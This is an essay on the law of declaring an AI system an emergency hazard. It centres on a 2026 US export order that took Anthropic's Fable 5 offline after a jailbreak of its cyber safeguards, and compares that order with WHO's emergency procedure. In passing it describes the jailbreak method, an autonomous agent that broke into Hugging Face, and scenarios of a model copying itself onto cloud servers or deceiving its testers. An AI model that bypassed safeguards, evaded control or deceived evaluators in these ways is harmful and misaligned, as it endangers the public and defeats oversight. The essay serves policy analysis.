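# Who should have authority to declare an AI system an emergency hazard

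## What it means to declare one AI system an emergency hazard

A hazard declaration is an official finding that one named AI system poses an imminent and serious danger. It gives a government the legal ground for an emergency order, a binding instruction to restrict, suspend or shut down the system. The system can keep running until the government issues that order. Regulators have long made similar findings about other products. In March 2019, for example, the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes abroad. Lawmakers have yet to settle who makes the finding for AI systems, what evidence it requires, how long the order lasts and what right of appeal the company has.

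The question became practical in mid-2026. On 12 June the AI company Anthropic disabled two of its models after the US government ordered it to suspend access for anyone who was not a US national (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the order as an unprecedented use of export control law. In July OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent running on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models; two days later, two members of Congress introduced a bill to create a federal shutdown power, which was still in committee at the end of November (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

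### The terms

A developer is the organization that trains and controls a model. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, even without the developer's consent.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general models. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators use the amount of computing as a proxy. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on federal oversight of advanced AI, a general-purpose model qualifies if its training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the shutdown bill from July, sets its threshold at more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices. Both thresholds can become outdated,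 because as training methods improve, a model may reach the same dangerous abilities with fewer operations. The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise its threshold by regulation but not lower it, which seems backwards to me.

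## What it means to declare one AI system an emergency hazard

A hazard declaration is an official finding that one named AI system poses an imminent and serious danger. It gives a government legal grounds to issue an emergency order, which is a binding instruction to restrict, suspend or shut down the system, but the declaration doesn't impose any of these measures itself. Regulators have long made similar findings about other products. In March 2019, for example, the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes abroad. Lawmakers have yet to settle who can make such a finding about an AI system, what evidence is required, how long the order lasts and what right of appeal the company has.

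The question became practical in mid-2026. On 12 June Anthropic disabled two of its models after the US government ordered it to suspend access for anyone who was not a US national, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order an unprecedented use of export control law. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July that an autonomous agent running on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and two days later two members of Congress introduced a bill, still in committee at the end of November, to create a federal shutdown power.

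### The terms

A developer is the company or other body that trains a model and controls it. Training produces the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, even without the developer's consent.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general models. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators measure computing instead. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on federal oversight of advanced AI, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including later fine-tuning. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the shutdown bill from July, sets its threshold at more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices. Both measures are proxies and can become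 outdated, because a model may reach the same dangerous abilities with fewer operations as training methods improve. The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise its threshold by regulation but includes no power to lower it, which seems backwards.

Developers and outside testers run capability evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, including harmful abilities such as helping to build a biological weapon. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) proposes using these evaluations as an early-warning stage in China's national emergency system, with developers setting danger thresholds and responses in advance.

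Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests, and a jailbreak is a way around them. People can easily confuse what a model is able to do with what its safeguards allow. An evaluation may show that a model can help design a weapon, even though the version customers use refuses to. Whether that system is a hazard then depends on how well its safeguards resist jailbreaks.

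Internal use means a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), a study of how ready the US government was for AI threats, describes a scenario in which the danger comes entirely from internal use. A developer sets an unreleased model to work on AI research, partly because it fears being beaten by a less careful competitor, and progress speeds up until nobody controls it. An order that covered only public products would not apply to this case. The FRONTIER Act would cover development and internal use as well as release.

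There remains the question of how bad a danger has to be. The FRONTIER Act's trigger is an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk, in the bill, is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

- the model gives help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available;
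- the model carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

"Imminent" means that the risk is "present or impending". On a literal reading, the harm itself can come later, so a model that creates a real chance of disaster next year could arguably qualify today.

### Three legal acts that share a word

People use "emergency" for an international alarm, a domestic state of emergency and a finding against a single product. These have quite different legal effects.

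The best-known alarm is the public health emergency of international concern, or PHEIC, which the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare under the International Health Regulations. WHO's *Emergencies* (2019) describes the regulations as a binding agreement among 196 countries. WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005) defines a PHEIC as an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the international spread of disease and may call for a coordinated response. The Director-General then issues temporary recommendations, for example on screening travellers or cargo. Although the treaty is binding, it defines these recommendations as "non-binding advice". Countries agreed in 2024 to add a graver category of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", whose definition appears in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision*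 (2024).

A domestic state of emergency changes what the declaring government may do. In the United States, the health secretary can declare a public health emergency and the President can declare a national one. These declarations release money, relax ordinary rules and activate powers that Congress has already written into law for emergencies. WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020 and the US health secretary declared a domestic one the next day, but neither declaration took a product off the market.

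Declaring one AI system an emergency hazard is a finding against a single product, like the grounding of the 737 MAX. It limits what one company may do with that product and can leave everyone else's rights unchanged. Under the FRONTIER Act, for instance, the order must name the developer and the model and describe the conduct that creates the danger.

The distinction matters because each act needs different checks. An official who shuts down a company's main product needs a formal appeal procedure, but one who issues non-binding advice can reasonably do without it, since governments that disagree can ignore the advice. A government might also use broad emergency powers against targets that had nothing to do with the original crisis, and a hearing for one company does little to prevent that.

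There is some evidence that governments will need both coordination and product orders in an AI crisis, at different moments. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) rated possible government actions against a library of crisis scenarios. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries were rated useful in almost every scenario. But mobilising institutions was rated able to stop the chain of events outright in just 4 percent of scenarios, compared with 32 percent for containing a deployed model, the highest share of any action. The pilot was small, covering 13 of 65 planned capabilities with at most two ratings each, and the paper treats the ranking as tentative. Still, it is plausible that coordination nearly always helps but cannot replace an order in the rarer cases when something has to be stopped.

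### Where the comparison with disease breaks down

Public health is an obvious model for these declarations because WHO has spent two decades deciding in public when uncertain evidence justifies an alarm. But an AI system differs from a disease in three ways that affect how a declaration should work.

A disease has no owner, and the closest equivalent is the country where the outbreak begins, which stands to lose trade and travel. WHO's Director-General must consult that country before declaring an emergency, but if the two cannot agree within 48 hours, the process continues without the country's consent. The country may present its case to the committee of outside experts that advises the Director-General. It may not ask for the meeting to be delayed, according to a summary of the rules from PAHO (2023), WHO's regional office for the Americas. An AI developer is in a much stronger position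 because it has property at stake, paying customers and lawyers, and both House bills would let it contest an order before the agency and then in federal court. A procedure for AI therefore has to produce a record that can hold up before a skeptical judge.

The comparison with WHO does hold for how a regulator gets its evidence. Countries must report a potential public health emergency of international concern to WHO within 24 hours of assessing it, so WHO depends for its evidence on the party with most to lose from a declaration. An AI regulator has the same problem, since the developer holds the usage logs, the test results and the model itself. WHO may also act on reports from other sources, after asking the country concerned to verify them, and an AI regulator would want a similar power.

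A developer that runs a model on its own servers can quickly stop it for everyone, whereas nobody can switch off a disease. An order to stop the model is therefore far more effective than any travel advice, but a mistaken one does far more damage, because hospitals, banks and power companies may depend on the system by then. The AI Kill Switch Act lists steps short of a full shutdown: slowing the model down, disabling one of its abilities, suspending particular accounts, and moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. A declaration that offers only "on" and "off" rules out these steps.

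Unlike influenza, an AI system has competitors. When a government suspends one company's model, customers go to another company's, so rivals have a motive to pass on alarming evidence and to lobby for the suspension. Their evidence may still be true, and they may well be among the few people able to judge it. But because declaring a hazard also shifts market share, the official who does so has to be able to show that the same facts would have led to the same order against any other company. A suspension could also reduce safety, because if the suspended developer was the careful one, its lead may pass to a less careful company.

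All of this assumes the developer still controls the weights. Once they are public, strangers can run copies on their own machines, and no single company can switch the model off. Theft has a similar effect. Wasil and colleagues warned that a leak of a powerful model's weights could significantly undermine the government's ability to respond. A model outside its developer's control does resemble a disease. Governments are left mostly with detection, defence and coordination, which an alarm is meant to support.

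### Four questions and two errors

Any procedure for declaring an AI system a hazard has to specify who decides, what evidence is required, how long the order binds before someone has to justify it again, and how it can be appealed. The decision could belong to a minister, a specialist regulator, an expert panel or a court. The evidence could be harm that has already happened or a test result suggesting that it could. The rules on appeal must cover whether the company is heard before the order or only afterwards, and whether an appeal brings a stay, which pauses the order's effect.

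Mengesha and colleagues argue that states have to settle well before a crisis who acts and with what authority. Their example is an unreleased frontier model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. If that happened today, who would notice, which agency would take charge, whom would it have to consult, and what law would let it make the cloud company shut the model down? If these questions aren't answered in advance, officials have to improvise. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) called the June order part of an "ad hoc regulatory regime".

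The answers also depend on one another, because every design trades off the same two errors: declaring too late, and declaring wrongly. A little arithmetic shows how. Let p be the probability that the system really is about to cause a disaster, H the net harm an order would prevent in that case, and C the cost of the order if the alarm is false. Issuing the order is the better bet when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, or in other words when

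p > C / (C + H).

Suppose H is $1 billion, the FRONTIER Act's threshold for catastrophic damage, and a mistaken suspension would cost the developer and its customers $100 million, a figure chosen only for illustration. Then the order is worth issuing at any probability above one in eleven, about 9 percent. If a shorter or narrower order reduces the cost of a mistake to $10 million, the required probability falls to about 1 percent. This is the argument for a provisional order, which lapses after a short fixed period and so can rest on weaker evidence. An official issues it on a preliminary judgment, before a full finding or hearing.

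The formula is much more useful for showing how the parts fit together than for deciding a real case. Nobody knows p. Mengesha and colleagues point out that experts disagree about AI timelines by orders of magnitude, and that disputes over whether a threshold has been crossed can block action. Evaluations may not settle p either. In the loss-of-control scenario that Wasil and colleagues describe, the testers doubt that they could tell if the model was deceiving them. The estimates of C will come largely from the developer, which has a strong incentive to make them high.

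People disagree most about H, the size of the feared harm. Someone who thinks a frontier model could kill millions can set H so high that the formula supports an order at almost any probability above zero. To people worried about delay, that is the right response to a harm nobody can undo. Critics can reply that the same reasoning would justify suspending nearly every frontier model, repeatedly, on speculation. The usual solution is to require some minimum of concrete evidence, however large the feared harm. This requirement will sometimes mean acting too late, but it is probably still worth having, because if officials could suspend any model at any time, they would have no real test to apply and courts would have nothing to review.

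The harm from a wrongful order is also easier to see than the harm from delay. A wrongful order has an identifiable victim within a day, usually an organization that can publicize its losses, while delay has no identifiable victims until the harm occurs. When an order does prevent a disaster, the public sees only that a model went offline and no catastrophe followed, which is also what it would see if the order had been a mistake.

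## The June 2026 order that took two AI models offline

It is still hard to tell whether the US order of June 2026 prevented a disaster or was a mistake. Anthropic's Fable 5 was offline for nearly three weeks, and no disaster followed. The company and the government never publicly agreed on whether there had been a disaster to prevent.

### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work, such as finding weaknesses in software before attackers do. Fable 5 was the public version. Smaller AI systems called classifiers monitor each conversation with it and block requests that look like they seek help with hacking. A less capable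 model handles those requests instead.

Before Fable 5's public release, US officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

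Then the government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around the safeguards. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. An administration official said the government tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026).

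At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Effective immediately, the company needed a licence to give either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world. This covered anyone without US citizenship or permanent residence, including Anthropic employees who had neither. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaches.

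The order left Americans free to use both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone that night.

### Two accounts of the danger

The government made its case mostly through officials' remarks. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, gave the fullest public account, which appears in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". On this view, the order was a reluctant last resort against a company that had put a consumer product ahead of safety.

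In his letter, Lutnick instead cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Officials also worried that Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

An official who had just heard of a hole in Fable 5's filter, when the product was three days old, had reasonable grounds for not waiting. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 behind a filter, so a hole could in principle expose the model's full capabilities. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled humans.

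Anthropic accepted that a bypass existed but disputed how much it allowed users to do. The company said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning one that opens up a wide range of dangerous abilities. It said the government had presented only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which gets a single kind of answer past the filter. According to Anthropic, the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

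Over the next two weeks, Anthropic ran the tasks from Amazon's report on other models. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. If these results are right, the bypass gave attackers only what they could already get from products the government had not restricted.

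This evidence is good, but it came from the company with the most at stake. It also covers only what Amazon's researchers elicited, and a determined attacker might have got more out of the same technique. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos.

Two days after the shutdown, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, among the people the order was meant to protect, asked the government in an open letter to lift the restrictions. Companies had been using Mythos to find their own weaknesses before attackers could, a former deputy national cyber director said in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, and the halt cut that work short. If the order was a mistake, the harm included weaker defences as well as lost revenue.

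### How the order ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed more than 100 US institutions on an approved list, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5. It also restored access for Anthropic's own foreign employees. For two weeks, the order had locked out some of the people who might have helped with repairs, a risk Rozenshtein had pointed out on 15 June.

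Fable 5 stayed under the restriction. Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. It went to a list of organizations that officials could vet one by one, whereas anybody could sign up for Fable, so Fable's safety depended entirely on the filter.

Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own AI testing body, tested both the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, their assessment of the old safeguards somewhat weakens the case for the original order.

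Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day. In return, as Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported, Anthropic agreed to do three things:

- look for security risks and deal with them before others find them;
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

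Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic also promised officials early access to its most advanced models and a share of its computing power for government tests. An order prompted by one jailbreak therefore led to obligations covering models that did not yet exist. Some of these obligations may be good policy, but Anthropic accepted them while Fable 5, its newest public model, was offline, which put it under pressure to agree.

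### How an export rule became an off switch

US export controls normally apply to things like advanced chips. A company that wants to send a controlled item to certain countries must first get a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau usually adds items to the controls by publishing a rule, but it can act faster by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately. According to Just Security, Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific customers in China.

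Lutnick relied on two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

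Both provisions require an export, and this is where lawyers had the most doubts. An export can mean sending an item abroad or releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, which is called a "deemed export". But someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives only an answer. The weights stay on the company's servers, and the user never sees them or the source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* called it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of the model. The bureau's past positions support this reading. In a 2016 rule, it said that potential access to a technology does not count as a release. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, it said that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls,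 which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

The government's best reply is probably that access can leak some of the technology through distillation, even if the weights never move. A rival can send a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, and Anthropic itself has often complained of Chinese laboratories doing this. Harvard Law Review answered with an analogy to ordinary software. Engineers can laboriously work back from a program's compiled version to its source code, yet the deemed-export rule explicitly excludes compiled code. If that possibility doesn't make sharing compiled code a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should make chat access one.

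Rozenshtein was more sympathetic and called the legal framework "facially plausible". The weights fit the definition of technology well, but a control on them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, not its customers. Some of a model's answers, such as working attack code, might also count as controlled technology, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and named no particular outputs.

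Lutnick also applied the second provision to every foreigner in the world, although it concerns military intelligence in a defined set of states. Mayer Brown thought the reported hacking abilities gave the concern about foreign military intelligence a factual basis, but found no precedent for basing a worldwide requirement on that concern.

A bigger problem than any of these, in my view, is that export law didn't fit the danger officials described. If anyone could turn Fable 5 into a cyber weapon, an American criminal could do so as easily as a foreign spy, but the order did nothing about American criminals. It became a full shutdown only because Anthropic couldn't tell foreign users from American ones. A company with good identity checks could have obeyed the order while serving the whole domestic market.

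### Who decided, on what evidence, for how long

Lutnick, a political appointee, signed the order. The procedure did not require a finding by technical experts, although CAISI is part of the same department and already had a testing partnership with Anthropic.

The letter stated a fear but gave no facts to support it. Anthropic had to work out which report had prompted the order. The detailed examination of Amazon's findings, with Anthropic present, began only after the models were offline. Acting before such an examination can be defensible in an emergency, and a provisional order would work the same way, but this order had no end date. The licence requirement applied "until further notice", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

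The condition for lifting the order was also unclear. On the first day, an official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which Anthropic could do little about. When Lutnick relaxed the order, the letters instead cited safeguards and promises from Anthropic.

Semafor reported that a Commerce spokesman pointed to how quickly the government had acted when Mythos 5 partly returned on 26 June. The order lasted only 18 days, but both sides badly wanted a deal. Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public, and a long ban on a leading model could have shaken confidence in the whole US industry. A small developer with less to offer in negotiations might have waited much longer.

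For review, Anthropic could apply for a licence from the department that had just imposed the requirement, or negotiate. Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) questioned Commerce about this new use of export controls in a letter of 18 June, but Congress had no formal part in the decision.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in the US that makes software for lawyers, brought the first court challenge, in Washington on 23 June. It asked a judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion had employees in Canada and said that Fable 5 was "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Its main argument was that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, which removed most of what Legion wanted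 a judge to undo, and the case does not appear to have produced a ruling on whether access is an export. If it did not, the government could still use that theory to justify another order.

### Was Anthropic a target?

Many people suspected that the order had little to do with a jailbreak, because the administration had been in a dispute with Anthropic since February. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's Claude models "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The Pentagon formally made the designation, which shuts a supplier out of defence contracts, on 3 March.

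Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts, because the department had used two different procurement laws, and the courts disagreed. The US District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the first designation in March and ruled it unlawful in August in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The judge found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no notice or chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum that officials wrote after taking two of the three measures at issue. The Pentagon mainly feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic presented undisputed evidence that it cannot access or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The judge concluded that the company could have "readily dispelled"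 the misunderstanding if anyone had asked.

The appeals court in Washington declined to pause the second designation in April and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it from performing national security tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and contract work. Neither court ruled on the export order.

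There were more direct grounds for suspicion in June. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. In Anthropic's tests, GPT-5.5 could do without any jailbreak what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report, yet GPT-5.5 stayed on sale.

The evidence against targeting is also fairly strong. Amazon, which raised the alarm, is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies its computing power, so it had a lot to lose if the company suffered. If the government did approve Fable 5's release days earlier, it is unlikely to have been looking for a pretext. Officials say they asked for a pause before they ordered anything. Commerce also let both models return within three weeks, which would be unlikely if it wanted to punish Anthropic.

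I think real alarm, handled badly, explains the facts at least as well as a grudge does, though both could have played a part. Just Security suggested that Commerce end the speculation by publishing what the threat was, what would fix it, and whether other companies' models had the same weakness. Without written reasons, outsiders could not check whether a competitor would have received the same order on the same facts.

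### The request to OpenAI

The closest thing to such a check came on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, when OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of vetted partners because the government had asked it to. OpenAI had shown officials the model's abilities in advance and told them who the partners were. This is probably the best evidence that officials were worried about powerful models in general, and not just about Anthropic. It doesn't show that the two companies were treated equally, since OpenAI received a request and Anthropic received an order with criminal penalties. However, the government says Anthropic had turned down a request first.

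A request is quick, can be narrow, and doesn't require anyone to stretch a statute. Restricting a model before its public launch also does far less damage than withdrawing one that people already rely on. OpenAI described the limited release as a short-term step towards wider availability. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal", and according to Axios the company said the government's reviews were not sustainable.

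OpenAI could legally refuse the request, but refusing would have been a considerable risk because Commerce had taken a rival's models offline two weeks earlier. The request also left outsiders with even less to contest than the export order did. Legion could at least ask a judge to vacate a government order, but a customer waiting for GPT-5.6 could object only to OpenAI's decision to delay its own product.

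## How the World Health Organization declares an emergency

The Commerce Department had no set procedure for deciding that Fable 5 was an emergency. WHO has had one for outbreaks since 2007, when the International Health Regulations of 2005 came into force. The World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of member countries that governs WHO, last revised it in *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024). The procedure starts with a national health authority and ends with a decision by one person, WHO's Director-General. Many of the steps have a deadline.

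### Reporting an event

A national authority that receives an urgent report has 48 hours to assess it. It works through a flow chart in Annex 2 of the regulations, WHO's *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events*, which has four questions:

1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
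4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. Otherwise, it reassesses the event when more information comes in. WHO also lists four diseases that a country must always report, whatever the answers: smallpox, wild-type polio, SARS and any new subtype of human influenza.

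The threshold for reporting is low because a report only starts WHO's own assessment. The fourth question is odd because it concerns how other governments will react rather than the disease itself. The prospect of lost trade is a country's main reason for keeping quiet, but under this question it counts towards the country's duty to report.

The Ebola outbreak of May 2026 shows how the questions work. It began in Ituri, an eastern province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and the cause was Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the better-known Ebola virus. According to WHO's *Ebola Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak*, investigators went to the area after reports that four health workers had died within four days. A laboratory in Kinshasa identified the virus on 15 May. The figures below come from WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), but the answers are illustrative,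 not Congo's own assessment.

- **Serious?** Yes. By 16 May there were 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths, and no approved vaccine or treatment for this virus.
- **Unusual or unexpected?** Probably. This was Congo's 17th Ebola outbreak, so Ebola alone was hardly a surprise, but unexplained clusters of deaths across several health districts were.
- **International spread?** Yes. Uganda had confirmed two cases in Kampala, in travellers from Congo with no apparent link to each other.
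- **Travel or trade restrictions?** Very likely. WHO felt it necessary to tell other countries not to close their borders.

Two "yes" answers would have been enough to require a report, and Congo arguably had them before the laboratory result. The deaths of four health workers within days of each other are serious and unusual, whatever the cause. A government can therefore have a duty to report an event before anyone knows what caused it.

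### Deciding whether it is an emergency

WHO generally has to keep a country's notification from other governments at first. It can share the information more widely once the Director-General declares an emergency, or earlier in some cases, such as when WHO has confirmed international spread or the country can't contain the outbreak. If WHO hears of an event from another source, the country has 24 hours to respond to a request for verification. WHO must also offer to help assess the risk. If the country refuses this help and the risk is large enough, WHO should tell other countries what it knows, but it can apply little pressure beyond that.

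A Director-General who thinks that an emergency is under way must consult the affected country. What happens next depends on whether they agree. If they do, the Director-General asks the Emergency Committee, the panel of outside experts, which temporary recommendations to make. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the committee also gives its view on whether there is an emergency at all, after the country has had a chance to present its case. Either way the final decision belongs to the Director-General, who must consider five things under Article 12:

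- information from the affected country;
- the Annex 2 questions;
- the committee's advice;
- scientific principles, the available evidence and other relevant information;
- the risks to human health, of international spread and of interference with international traffic.

The article gives these factors no weights and sets no standard of proof.

After consulting Congo and Uganda, the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared the emergency on 17 May 2026, two days after the laboratory result and before the committee had met. The committee first met on 19 May and agreed with him, according to WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), and he issued temporary recommendations on 22 May.

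This sequence shows that Article 12 is awkwardly drafted. It lists the committee's advice among the things the Director-General "shall consider" in deciding whether there is an emergency, but on 17 May the committee had not yet given any. Tedros could rely on another paragraph of the article, under which the Director-General consults the committee only on recommendations if the affected country agrees that there is an emergency. That reading makes sense because waiting for the committee to meet would delay the warning, but it also means that outside experts are consulted before a declaration mainly when the country objects.

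### The definition, clause by clause

A PHEIC is "an extraordinary event" that meets two conditions, and almost every word in the definition leaves room for judgement.

An emergency must be an "extraordinary event", but the regulations define only "event". An event can be an outbreak or just an occurrence that creates a potential for disease, so nobody has to be ill yet. Disease means any illness that could significantly harm people, "irrespective of origin or source", so illness caused by a chemical leak or an engineered virus counts. In May 2026 WHO declared an emergency partly because it knew so little about the outbreak. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which pointed to a much larger outbreak than anyone had detected.

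The International Health Regulations define a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) as an extraordinary event "which is determined, as provided in these Regulations," to meet certain criteria. An outbreak, however severe, is therefore not a PHEIC until the Director-General decides that it is.

The event must "constitute a public health risk to other States" through the spread of disease between countries. A "risk" is a likelihood, so the disease need not have crossed a border yet. An outbreak that kills thousands in one country but threatens no other would not qualify. The two Kampala cases easily met this condition in 2026.

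The event must also "potentially require a coordinated international response." The word "potentially" makes this condition easy to meet, and WHO dealt with it in one sentence.

WHO's definition of an emergency contains no numbers, unlike the FRONTIER Act's threshold for a catastrophic risk. The Director-General can therefore declare an emergency with ten confirmed cases, but critics have very little to measure the decision against.

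### What a declaration changes

Many of the binding duties in the regulations apply whether or not there is an emergency. The declaration itself mostly produces advice.

| Measure | Legal force |
|---|---|
| Reporting possible emergencies and answering WHO's requests for verification | Binds countries at all times |
| Temporary recommendations, such as screening travellers as they leave | Advice only |
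| Telling WHO within 48 hours about any measure outside its recommendations that stops or delays travellers or goods for more than a day, and giving the reasons | Binds countries |
| Issuing temporary recommendations and informing all countries | Binds the Director-General after a declaration |
| Helping other countries get vaccines, medicines and equipment | Binds countries, but only "subject to applicable law and available resources" |

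The recommendations can be detailed. In May 2026 WHO advised Congo and Uganda to screen everyone leaving through airports, ports and land crossings, and to monitor each patient's contacts for 21 days. It did not recommend that other countries suspend flights or turn travellers away. A government that did either would have to explain its reasons to WHO, which could ask it to reconsider. The regulations contain no penalty for refusing, so compliance with even the binding duties depends largely on governments' goodwill and their wish to avoid embarrassment.

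Temporary recommendations lapse after three months unless the Director-General extends them, for up to three months at a time. They can't continue past the second World Health Assembly after the declaration, which limits them to between one and two years. WHO reissued its Ebola advice in August (*Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026) and updated it again in November (WHO, 2026). By then the outbreak had passed 11,000 reported cases and 5,400 deaths (WHO, 2026).

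Only the advice expires automatically. A PHEIC continues until the Director-General decides that the event no longer meets the definition. The longest, for polio, was declared in 2014 and was still open more than a decade later.

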